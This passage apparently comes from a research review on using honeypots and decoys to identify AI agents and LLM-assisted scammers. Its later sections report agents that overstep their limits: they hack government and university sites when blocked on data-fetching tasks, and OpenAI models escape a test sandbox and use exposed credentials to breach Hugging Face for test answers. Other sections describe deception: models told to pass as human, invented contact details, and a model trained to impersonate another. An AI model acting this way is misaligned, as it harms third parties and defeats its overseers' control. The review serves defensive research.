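where *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the probability that A gives the input *x*, and the sum covers every possible input. The distance is 0 if A and B answer with the same probabilities and 1 if they never give the same answer. Averaging it over all pairs of configurations gives the discriminative power.

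Suppose a form asks for the reason for access, and three configurations answer as follows.

| Reason | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| Audit | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Testing | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The distance between A and B is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) = 0.6. The distance is 0.5 between B and C and 0.1 between A and C, so the form's discriminative power, the average of the three, is 0.4. If A and B were equally common, a researcher could correctly identify which of them gave a single answer 80% of the time. For A and C the figure would be 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A form can therefore have a fairly high average distance and still barely separate one pair of models.

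Nobody knows these probabilities for real agents, so the team estimated them indirectly. An agent running Claude Opus 5 designed each trap, and in every round each of five models attacked it three times. Another agent then tried to sort the records by model without seeing the labels. After the attacks, the researchers also asked each attacking agent whether it had thought the server was a honeypot and why it had acted as it did, and they used the answers in the next revision. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but it can still help the designer notice an odd detail.

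### Choosing among several names

Agents often gave names that weren't their own. Across the three traps that asked for a name, they sent 16,925 names, and 7,854 of these belonged to another model or to none. Thirteen of the 15 models tested gave the name of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point, perhaps because that name is common in their training data. One run with Grok 4.6 gave 69 different names in 123 connection attempts.

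The researchers take the first valid name an agent gives. A name is valid if it has the right format, refers to an LLM and is not on a list of placeholders and commonly borrowed names. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 sent six borrowed names, then its own, then another borrowed one, and the rule picked its own. The rule identified the model in 89% of runs, which is all but one of the runs in which the agent ever gave its true name. Taking the first name, valid or not, would have identified the model in 76%.

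The list has to change as companies retire models, which makes trends harder to measure. The rule is also less reliable for old models with downloadable weights. Nobody can rent a proprietary model after its developer withdraws it, but an attacker who kept a copy of an open model can still run it. If that model were on the list, the rule would discard its true name.

An agent can give a valid but incorrect model name even when it isn't posing as another agent. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that resell access to models and may silently substitute a different model from the one advertised. An agent using such a reseller might give the advertised model's name while running on a different model. Scripts can also send false names, as the credential thief that posed as GPTBot and ClaudeBot did.

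### Recognizing a model's writing

When an agent gives no valid name, the researchers try to identify its model from what it wrote. Their software counts sequences of two to five characters within words, giving more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts. It averages these counts over everything the agent wrote in a run and finds the known model with the most similar average. Adding a new model takes only a few sample runs and no retraining. More elaborate methods did no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

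### Recognizing the harness

The harness affects the writing less, but it controls what happens to a command and its output. A fourth trap imitates a system for updating a fleet of machines and tests how the harness handles them without asking the agent anything.

Its log appears to leak three credentials. Some harnesses hide most of a password or token before the model sees it, and the kinds of credentials they hide vary by harness.

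| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

Every harness leaves at least one credential intact, so the agent can always continue. If the agent logs in with the complete three-part token, the harness must be OpenCode or Claude Code. If it sends a shortened token, how the middle was cut shows which harness it used.

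The trap also takes 150 seconds to answer one ordinary-looking request. Some harnesses stop a slow command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. The server can record when the connection closes and whether other requests arrive during the wait. The request looks like one that will be answered immediately, so the agent has little reason to set its own time limit, and the trap usually measures the harness's default. The trap also prompts the agent to check several machines, and overlapping checks suggest that the harness runs commands in parallel.

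The researchers looked up the default settings of about twenty harnesses in their source code. Each observation rules out the harnesses whose defaults don't match it, so the researchers can identify a harness even if they have never seen it attack the honeypot.

In a test with the four harnesses in the table, the rules identified the right one in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, they relied on observations that only the harness could have produced, and every identification was correct. In another 47%, they relied on weaker clues that the model could also have produced, for example by setting its own time limit. Three of the six failures were sessions of only four to six requests, which provided too little evidence.

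The 96% accuracy for Claude Code is harder to interpret, because Claude Code ran only Claude Opus 5 and no other harness ran that model. Most of these identifications used the weaker clues, so some may have reflected the model's habits rather than the harness's. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, avoided this problem for three open-source web agents by running them all on the same model.

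### How well it worked in the laboratory

The main experiment covered 15 models, most of them run in Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Each run gave the agent one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords, copying sensitive data or getting in without attracting attention, worded in one of five ways. Many of the most capable proprietary models refused to attack anything, so the experiment produced little data on them. The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the right model.

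| Evidence | MCP trap | A2A trap | Login trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing only | 45% | 54% | No writing collected |
| Name, or writing if there was no valid name | 91% | 92% | No writing collected |

The agents' writing alone was enough to identify about half of them correctly, while random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar tasks, falling to 36% on the MCP trap. The combined method stayed at 90 to 92% on both traps, even on tasks or harnesses left out of its training data. This is mainly because it depends on the agent's name, which the agent can give whatever its task or harness.

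The 90 to 92% therefore largely measures how readily agents identify themselves. Pasquini and colleagues also ran six models with instructions to conceal their identity. The agents usually complied, so the names they gave were nearly useless, but their writing was about as recognizable as without those instructions. Roughly four in five of these runs could be identified from the writing, a much better result than in the main experiment, but the test was easier because it used fewer models, a single task and sample texts from the same models and harnesses.

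The researchers suggest accepting a name only if they already have samples of that model's writing. This would protect against some false names but would also discard true names from new models. In a small trial on the open internet, the traps identified an attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in the experiments. Under the stricter rule, the software would have ignored that name and matched the agent's writing to the most similar model it had samples of. It might be better to report the name and the writing match separately, and to count an agent as unidentified when they conflict.

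### Evidence from commands and clicks

A honeypot that collects no prose from an agent can still record the shell commands it runs. Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, uses these commands to identify the agent's model family, such as Claude or Qwen. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Trace identified the correct family in 98% of sessions.

That doesn't make commands better evidence than names or prose. Trace chose among seven models, one from each family, so it never had to distinguish close relatives such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. It was also trained and tested on a single hacking exercise, and it doesn't try to identify the harness. Its big practical advantage is that an ordinary login honeypot already records commands, so it doesn't need forms that might look odd.

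Habits of this kind can depend heavily on the harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified 14 models from their clicks, scrolling and timing on websites, with scores of up to 96% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications. But software trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, an unfamiliar harness lowered the accuracy of the writing test by at most four percentage points, which suggests that an agent's prose depends less on the harness than its clicks do.

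Many real visits may also be too short to provide this kind of evidence. Lugoloobi and colleagues' method scored an average of 0.27 after ten actions and 0.72 after a hundred. The 24 sources that attacked the 2026 MCP decoy averaged about 47 actions each, though the comparison is rough because shell commands and clicks aren't equivalent.

### Models that nobody has on file

All these accuracies come from experiments in which the researchers knew the right answer, and in most of them that answer was on the list of candidates. A method that always picks from its list will mislabel every new model as one of the listed models. If attackers switched to a new release, the records could show a surge in the use of whichever listed model it most resembled.

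A method can allow for models missing from its list by answering "unknown", but it loses some accuracy. Wang and colleagues' method, LIDAR, gives an agent small coding tasks and observes how it checks its work, recovers from a failed test and handles a test that contradicts its instructions. It picked the right model out of 24 in 91 to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. When the researchers left some models off the list and let it answer "unknown", it identified the model correctly for only 71 to 76% of agents running listed models, and wrongly picked a listed model for 12 to 15% of agents running unlisted ones. A decoy would probably do worse, since its owner can't set the agent's task.

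Unlisted models can be unexpectedly hard to notice. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to identify when it was on the list, but when it was left off, on three of four sets of tasks the software did worse than chance at recognizing it as new.

Researchers can also test whether two visits came from the same agent without identifying its model. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used software that identified, with 98% accuracy, which of six models had written one side of a conversation. They couldn't check this on real scammers because nobody knew which models, if any, the scammers used. So they trained other software to judge whether two conversations came from the same model with the same instructions.

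Given one related and one unrelated pair of conversations, this software scored the related pair higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes it useful for checking a suspected link but poor for searching a large log. At one setting, it found 36.7% of related pairs and wrongly linked 9.5% of unrelated ones. A log of 1,000 visits, ten from each of 100 agents, would contain 4,500 related pairs and 495,000 unrelated ones. The software would find about 1,650 true links and 47,000 false ones, so about one link in 30 would be correct. The unrelated pairs in the test all shared a model and differed only in their instructions, so errors might be rarer in a more varied log. Comparing 50 conversations from each suspect raised the 77% to 94%.

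The corresponding figure was 81% for conversations with the San Diego team's fake victims, after the researchers removed messages that scammers had repeated. But most of those scammers were probably people, so the software may have recognized a person's habits or a gang's script rather than an AI agent's configuration.

### Altered models and mixed teams

An attacker can also train an existing model further, for instance so that it no longer refuses to hack. It is unclear which name such a model would give or how much of its original style would remain. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used specially built prompts to trace most of the altered models they tested back to their originals. They recognized 94% of the further-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, with no false matches. But they could send their prompts directly to the model, which a decoy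 can't do.

A model can also be trained to resemble another. *GhostPrint*, a method from *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026), trains a weaker model to pass identification tests as a stronger one. It was designed for dishonest sellers of AI services, who profit directly from the deception. An attacker gains less from passing as a particular model, and would have to expect a test that justified the effort. Neither Pasquini and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their methods against a model trained to imitate another.

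Using several models in one attack makes them harder to identify, even if nobody is trying to deceive. An operator may use a cheap model to look for targets and a better one to attack them, and some harnesses have a second model summarize long output before the main one reads it. The rule for names would identify only the model that made the first valid connection. The writing test averages all the text in a run, so if one model wrote the log entry and another wrote the risk assessment, the average might be closest to a third model that wasn't used. Researchers could test each text separately, but each test would then be based on less writing.

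## Telling whether a chat partner is a machine

A stranger who writes to a fake profile leaves little evidence besides messages, whereas an agent that attacks a server leaves a record of its commands and connections. A person may have written, translated or merely approved any of the stranger's messages.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) gives the fullest account so far of how scammers use LLMs. It studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and five scam victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level scam work, most of them as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

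The insiders said that junior workers contact strangers, drop those who seem poor or suspicious, and chat with the rest for weeks, following a playbook. Once a victim trusts the scammer, senior staff take over and handle the fake investments. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the junior work. The paper's claim that 87% of scam labour consists of systematized conversation that LLMs could readily take over is based on this division, and other compounds may divide the work differently.

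From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to refine rough drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, or suggest replies to victims' messages that they pasted in. Fewer than 35% described more automated practices, such as having an LLM write opening messages or using one to chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported an LLM agent that handled the whole trust-building stage or a whole scam.

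LLM use was therefore routine where these people worked. The interviews can't show how common it was elsewhere, because the researchers found insiders through charities, survivors' networks and existing contacts.

### Grades of automation

A honeypot would have classified all 34 of those insiders as AI if its definition included any scammer who used an LLM, but probably none if it included only conversations with no person involved. With an "AI or not" label, the share of AI scammers could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the definition.

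It is more useful to ask whether an LLM wrote a message and whether a person decided to send it than to ask whether the chat partner is a machine. Either answer can change during a conversation, so researchers should grade each stage separately. The grades below use evidence a decoy could collect.

| Grade | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM detected | A person may be writing everything | None of the signs below |
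| Language help | An LLM translates or polishes a person's draft | A stray request to improve a sentence |
| Suggested replies | An LLM writes replies and a person sends them | Answers typical of a model, but signs of a person at work |
| Partial automation | Software runs the early chat and a person takes over, often for the payment | Unattended replies at first, then a change in timing, style and answers |
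| Full automation | Software runs everything from greeting to payment | Unattended replies throughout, even when a payment goes wrong |

A grade is usually a minimum estimate of how much a scammer uses an LLM. A scammer who asks an LLM to improve one sentence may have it write whole replies at other times, and a scammer in the lowest grade may be hiding their LLM use well.

Yao and colleagues found a Telegram chat that a yes-or-no label can't describe. It opened with an account that Telegram identified as a bot, and the replies then became more personal. The researchers could not tell whether a person had taken over or an LLM was answering. They could have labeled the greeting as automated and left the rest unlabeled.

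### A week with an LLM

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an LLM could do the junior workers' job. They recruited 36 volunteers, but four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew. The remaining 22 each chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, believing that both were people. One was an LLM agent that mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person from the lead researcher's university who had six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

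The volunteers trusted the LLM more overall (p = 0.007). About ten people (46%) installed the LLM's app, and about four (18%) installed the human partner's.

The trust result is fairly convincing for such a small sample, because each volunteer rated both partners. The difference in installations is harder to interpret because the LLM recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may just have preferred the first. The human partners also lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The experiment shows that an LLM from early 2025 could win a stranger's trust within a week, but not that it could outdo a professional scammer or get anyone to hand over money.

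Some volunteers briefly suspected the LLM, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias. But hindsight would increase people's confidence in their guesses, not their accuracy, and 22 people guessing at random would do this well only about once in 16,500 tries. The conversations evidently differed in ways that people used only when they had a reason to compare. This may also explain why people do so much worse with isolated texts. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites a study in which human raters recognized LLM-written text only slightly more often than chance. A honeypot can routinely compare a suspect's messages with those of known people and known agents.

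It is unclear whether anyone has since automated a whole romance scam. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than an LLM. This is hard to reconcile with Chatterbox's low model costs for similar work from the victim's side. Insiders also said the payment stage was too important to leave to software, which seems a better explanation for keeping people there.

### Reply times and memory

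Reply times are easier to fake in chat than on a server, because nobody in a chat expects an immediate answer. Gressel and colleagues' agent added random delays of several minutes, split long replies into short bursts, made typing errors and went offline at night. A slow reply during waking hours is therefore not evidence of a person. A reply within a second suggests automation, but some scammers in the ScamChatBot study replied that fast with prepared messages, which don't obviously require an LLM.

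The times at which a chat partner writes are also weak evidence of whether it is a machine. Spokoyny and colleagues report that scammers sent Chatterbox few messages in the early morning and most between 14:00 and 18:00. This looks like people working shifts, but Chatterbox may have caused part of the pattern, because its personas kept realistic sleeping hours and scammers would often have been replying to them.

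Using several decoys together could make reply timing more informative. Some scammers contacted more than one of Chatterbox's personas. If five personas each sent the same scammer a different question within a minute, a person would have to answer them in turn, while software could send five relevant replies at once. Such quick replies would be evidence of software, although a team of people sharing an account could also produce them. Slower replies would be little evidence of a person, because an operator could slow the software down.

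Consistency over weeks doesn't reliably separate machines from people either. Gressel and colleagues' agent worked from the last 20 messages and a summary of each earlier day, so it could lose any detail that the summary left out. At times it forgot a participant's name or introduced itself again, then apologised for being forgetful, and participants accepted the excuse. But several workers in a scam compound may share a victim, and one who is new to the chat could make the same mistakes. Good recall is also weak evidence of a machine, because a person can scroll back through the chat, and scam workers are told to find out each victim's job, family and daily routine at the start.

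### Leaks and invented details

Asking a chat partner directly whether it is a machine is useless if the operator has prepared for the question. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models to pass as human, then asked them five versions of "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. The models never disclosed that they were AIs.

Messages sent by mistake are better evidence. One scammer talking to Chatterbox sent a message in Chinese that translates as "I like sincere, meaningful ways of communicating, please improve this sentence." The scammer had presumably meant to paste it into a chatbot. The message is good evidence that the scammer was using an LLM and copying text by hand, which rules out full automation at that moment. Such mistakes are far too rare to show how many scammers use LLMs. Spokoyny and colleagues report only this one from hundreds of conversations, although every insider in the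 later interviews described using ChatGPT.

Unattended software would make different mistakes than a human would. Chatterbox's own models sometimes wrote both sides of the conversation, or added a comment on whether their message was appropriate, until the researchers forced the output into a fixed format. A scammer's software could make the same mistakes.

A model might also refuse to continue the scam. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Muse stopped to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120. A seller who suddenly warns the buyer about his own offer is probably a model. But an operator would choose a model that cooperates, and GLM, Nemotron and Qwen never refused or warned the buyer.

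When a wary buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real, findable person, some of Squire's sellers made up names and phone numbers, which a decoy could check. All 33 invented numbers were in the 555 range that American films use for fictional numbers. A human scammer has little reason to give a number that nobody can call. Asking for a number has no downside for a decoy, although the operator could remove this clue by supplying a working one.

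### Detectors for AI-written text

AI-text detectors estimate from the wording alone whether an LLM wrote something. They do well on long texts with a single author. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false positive rates when the researchers counted only the label "AI" as a detection. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" and accepted less confident results. The "mixed" label would fit scam chats more often than most texts, since so many scammers use LLMs to polish or translate their own words.

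Other features of scam chats make mistakes likely. The messages are short, and many scammers write in a second language. False positives disproportionately affect non-native English speakers, according to work cited in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025). Scam workers also copy sentences from playbooks, and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors often misjudge formulaic human writing.

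In *TBTrackerX* (NDSS security symposium, 2026), Akhtar, Masood and colleagues tested two detectors on messages from real scammers. In March 2024 they posted short pleas on X, such as "I need help with my metamask account" (MetaMask is a cryptocurrency wallet), and collected 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. The table shows how many accounts the better detector flagged.

| What the accounts offered | Accounts | Flagged as AI-written |
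|---|---|---|
| Fake technical support | 1,201 | 84% |
| Illicit products | 724 | 82% |
| Fake giveaways | 504 | 23% |
| Legitimate services, such as logo design | 247 | 77% |

The giveaway accounts mostly sent very short messages like "DM me", which probably explains their low figure. Akhtar and colleagues think at least 70% of the accounts in each of the other groups may have used LLMs. That is possible, but OpenAI released these detectors in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2, a much older model. Nobody knows which accounts really used an LLM, so the percentages are not error rates and could be far too high or far too low.

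Published error rates for scam conversations usually measure how often a system misjudges whether a conversation is a scam, not whether the scammer is a human or an AI. For example, *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports four false alarms in 150 harmless conversations, or 2.7%, and *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 60.2% for a model that had extra training in spotting fraud.

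Gressel and colleagues' test of safety filters has the same limitation. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering a week, and ran them through three filters. OpenAI's flagged 18.8%, Meta's Llama Guard 3 2.0%, and Google's Perspective 1.6%. Every flag was a false alarm over an innocent remark, so the researchers put the true detection rate at zero. Llama Guard caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which use open threats. Friendly manipulation apparently gets past these filters whether a person or a machine writes it, at least in simulated chats that stop before anyone asks for money.

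None of these studies gives an error rate for recognizing AI in real scam conversations, because the researchers didn't know who or what had written the messages. They could estimate false positives from scambaiters' archives that predate ChatGPT, much as the admissions study used old essays, though older scams may read differently. They could estimate how many agents a test misses by sending their own agents to the decoys.

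### Questions that people and models answer differently

Test questions work better than detectors for short messages because the content of the answer matters more than its style. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) put 11 questions from research on cognitive biases to 914 people and 12 LLMs. One asked how many different two-person committees a group of ten could form. A model can immediately work out that the answer is 45, but many people would guess. Another asked for the next colour on a roulette wheel after four blues in a row. Their software classified respondents by patterns across all their answers, not by any single answer.

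When set to catch 95% of the LLM responses, the software mislabelled 1.3% of people, or 1.9% with only three questions. The rate was still only 2.6% for three recent models when the researchers trained the software without any model from the same company. The software also worked well against a system designed to impersonate people in surveys.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents took a survey, and no single check caught all of them. The agents' free-text answers differed from people's much more than their timing or ratings did. These were differences between group averages, so they don't show how often a test would misjudge an individual respondent.

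Detecting machines is harder in scam chats than in surveys. The participants in Dgani and colleagues' study were native English speakers who had agreed to answer questions, while a scammer can ignore a puzzle or change the subject. As with Palisade's server, false alarms could also outnumber real detections if agents are rare. If six of the 568 scammers Chatterbox engaged had been AI agents, a test as accurate as Dgani and colleagues' would have caught five or six of them and wrongly flagged about seven people.

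A human worker who pastes a test question into ChatGPT will also give a model's answer. Such answers can therefore support grading a chat as using suggested replies, but they support a grade of full automation only if other evidence shows that nobody was checking the messages. The questions could also help detect when a person takes over from a model, which has probably happened if a scammer answers like a model for two weeks and then like a person once the conversation turns to money.

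### Accounts that work together

Comparing many accounts can reveal automation that isn't apparent in a single conversation. More than 75% of the giveaway accounts that Akhtar and colleagues studied had posted at least five replies in a row no more than 15 seconds apart. About half of the replies from fake support accounts put an email address in brackets, as software filling in a template might. Twenty of the contact details in those replies each came from at least ten accounts, whereas no two accounts offering legitimate services shared a contact.

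The wording of the replies is weaker evidence. Replies within each group had similar meanings but few words in common, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as deliberate paraphrasing to avoid X's filters. However, the legitimate accounts' replies were also very similar in meaning, so the similarity may be partly due to everyone answering the same short plea.

Three reviewers examined the accounts that were still active and labelled 96% of them as bots. They looked for repeated phrases, shared templates and regular posting times, so they could also have labelled people copying from a script as bots. Bots can also show these signs without using an LLM. In preliminary tests, the replies matched the language of the post even when the keyword that attracted them was in another language, but either an LLM or ordinary translation software could do that.

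The decoy account never wrote back, so it recorded only the opening of each scam. Many replies directed the victim to an email address, where a person, an LLM or a set of prepared messages might have answered. The study is good evidence of automated greetings on a large scale, but it does not show whether the later stages were automated.

### When both sides are LLMs

If one LLM plays the scammer and another plays the victim, a conversation can run from greeting to payment without any person involved. Squire simulated this in 1,200 conversations by having each model play both the furniture seller and the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of them (61%), usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. No real money changed hands, and the models did not have to open accounts or post advertisements. Full automation looks more likely in quick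 scams like this than in romance-baiting, where specialists take over at the payment stage.

Long conversations would become poor evidence that a decoy is convincing, because two models can exchange pleasantries indefinitely. Squire's software stopped a conversation when this happened, or after 12 turns, and a real decoy would need a similar rule.

The two models can also add made-up details to the record. Kimi gave a wary buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. A decoy that logged such numbers would be recording false leads, so researchers should check contact details outside the chat before counting them.

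The victim's character also affects what the scammer reveals. In the conversations where the seller went along with the scam, the three easier buyers paid 87 to 92% of the time and the wary one paid 21% of the time. Only the wary buyer insisted that the seller give an identity, which drew out the invented names and numbers. A decoy that plays only lonely, trusting people might never elicit this behaviour.

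Simulations like Squire's could also supply conversations whose author is known, unlike tests on real scammers. The simulations would have to run for weeks rather than a few turns, use different models for the two sides, and give the scammer the delays and typing errors that Gressel and colleagues gave theirs. Otherwise a detector might learn to recognize only agents that aren't trying to hide.

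## Deciding whether an agent is malicious and who is behind it

A researcher can know which model and harness a visitor used without knowing whether anybody meant harm. Spitzner's premise that every contact with a honeypot is suspect worked well when few people had reason to look for unused servers, but it works less well now that ordinary software opens addresses by the million. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot collect web pages, and other programs open a page when a chatbot user asks about it. Security firms and researchers also scan the whole internet for badly protected systems.

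Harmless and hostile visitors may be looking for the same thing. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that finds exposed copies of n8n and Langflow, two tools for building automated workflows, and its Unit 42 team discovered an attacker whose agent was searching for both. A decoy imitating n8n could have received much the same first request from the product and the attacker's agent.

A sudden rise in contacts can also have an ordinary explanation. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes a honeypot sensor that, on 10 March, began receiving requests naming AI products such as Claude and OpenClaw. Other sensors in the same network first reported such requests that day too. The requests all seemed to come from one address, which had been scanning Bruneau's sensor for other things since January, so someone had probably just added a few words to an existing list of search terms.

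### A ladder of acts

What a visitor does after arriving is better evidence. The acts below run from the least to the most incriminating.

| Act | Example | What it supports | Harmless explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | Opening a connection | Somebody or something found the address | Crawlers, security scans, research |
| Reading | Listing tools, opening files | Interest in what the decoy holds | Indexing, an agent following links |
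| Trying a credential | Logging in to the decoy with a password found there | Willingness to enter without permission | A hired tester at the wrong address, an agent that assumes the password is for its use |
| Using it elsewhere | Trying a key from the decoy on a cloud account | A wish to profit from the key or learn what it opens | A researcher checking whether a leak is real, an agent breaking rules to finish a task |
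| Causing harm | Stealing data, running up a bill | Malice or serious carelessness | Few |

The choice of rung greatly affects any count. For the 2026 MCP decoy, counting every source that spoke the protocol as an attacker would have given about 25 times as many attackers as counting only those that exploited it. Some of the other sources may also have had bad intentions but found nothing they wanted, so counts at the higher rungs are minimums.

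Honeypots rarely produce evidence for the top rung, because their owners try to make harm impossible. The most they usually record is an attempt.

### What the stolen keys showed

The fake Amazon keys that hrbrmstr put on decoy web servers are a good test of the ladder. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 of the 53 keys (the post also gives the total as 52). Within ten seconds it was trying to run a language model with them. Amazon refused all 19 attempts because the keys came with a rule denying every action.

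hrbrmstr suggests that the thief wanted to sell working keys, use the model for free or find out what else the keys would open. A researcher surveying leaks might test keys as well, and the script's opening request did contain the words "aws_leak_probe". But a researcher could simply ask Amazon whose key it was, which costs the owner nothing. Running a model would have charged the owner. At about one attempt per key, the thief seems to have been checking which ones worked before doing anything else with them.

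The forged crawler names also suggest bad intent. The script's author presumably hoped to get past filters that let well-known crawlers through. The real GrokBot connects from addresses that its developer publishes, so one lookup is enough to identify an impostor. Disguise alone would be weaker evidence, since people who collect web data for ordinary purposes also disguise their bots.

None of this shows that an LLM decided to steal or use the keys. The script's author chose in advance what to steal and where to try it. An agent could have written the script, but the decoys would have recorded the same requests either way. The ten-second gap doesn't distinguish a script from an agent either, because Amazon's probable AI agent was just as fast.

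The case provides even less evidence about who was responsible. hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing tools. On 3 September, other machines used stolen keys to ask about Amazon's limits on sending emails and text messages, which would interest a spammer. These machines had not taken the keys themselves, and hrbrmstr attributes the requests to a separate operator. Giving each visitor a different fake key can help researchers connect a theft to a later use, but whoever uses the key may have bought it from the thief.

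### Hacking attempts on ordinary errands

When a script uses a stolen key, that is good evidence that its author wanted it to, but an AI agent can use one even if its operator didn't want that.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, describes apparent AI agent activity in the records of a public security service. Users give urlquery.net a web address, and it opens the page and reports what it finds. Agents with restricted internet access had apparently found that they could use it to fetch pages. The researchers published tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from such agents.

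On 6 March 2026, for example, an agent tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a direct request failed, it used a tool that extracts text from web pages. When that failed too, it hid a small program inside a web address and gave the address to urlquery.net to open. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same technique. The researchers also found simpler requests from November 2025, but were less confident that the same agents had made them.

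In three cases, agents whose tasks had nothing to do with hacking tried to hack a site when they couldn't get its data by normal means. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents made only a few attempts on each, and the researchers saw no sign that any succeeded.

Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a swarm of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed was its own. They did not make the same direct link for the New Mexico attempt.

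The urlquery.net records left out a lot, since agents could also have run private scans or reached the sites by other routes. On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. Cable and colleagues think this incident probably overlaps with the one they found. If so, the urlquery.net records showed only a handful of failed probes from an attack that had succeeded.

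A follow-up a week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), showed more clearly what such agents were trying to do. It found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June through a Portuguese web archive. One request contained a crude, unsuccessful SQL injection, text meant to make a database ignore its usual filters.

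The agents' requests had the same year, measure and states as a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of how well AI systems find information. The question asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who reported race-related bullying. Somebody was apparently training or testing the agents on a search task, and the agents treated the site's defences as an obstacle to completing it.

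More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai". Such a tag is as easy to forge as a crawler's name, and it may not have been meant to identify the sender. In one published example, the digits after "oai" are a timestamp, precise to a fraction of a second, from shortly before the archive fetched the page, so the tag may only have made each address unique. The tag is modest evidence of who was behind the agents, and the match with the test question is better evidence of what they were doing.

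### Harmful conduct without a malicious operator

The agent that visited the Education Department did try to break in, so if a decoy had recorded it, it would have belonged fairly high on the ladder. But it would have been wrong to conclude that a criminal had sent it.

Agents with no malicious operator have also reached the top. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found other people's credentials exposed on the internet and used them in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

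OpenAI then reviewed its models' past behaviour. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists other conduct the company found, including bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials and "agent spam" (unwanted posts on other people's sites). OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

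OpenAI was not the only tester to lose control of its agents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through 122 attempts at simulated hacking challenges and found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). All were unsuccessful, but they targeted real people and organisations.

These incidents make an agent's use of a stolen key weaker evidence that its operator is malicious. Suppose 1,000 visitors reach a decoy, 50 of them sent by malicious operators, and 30 of those 50 take a key and use it elsewhere. If one in 1,000 of the other visitors does the same, about 97% of the visitors who used a key had malicious operators. If one in 100 does, the figure drops to 76%. Nobody has measured how often ordinary agents do this, and the rate may change with each new model.

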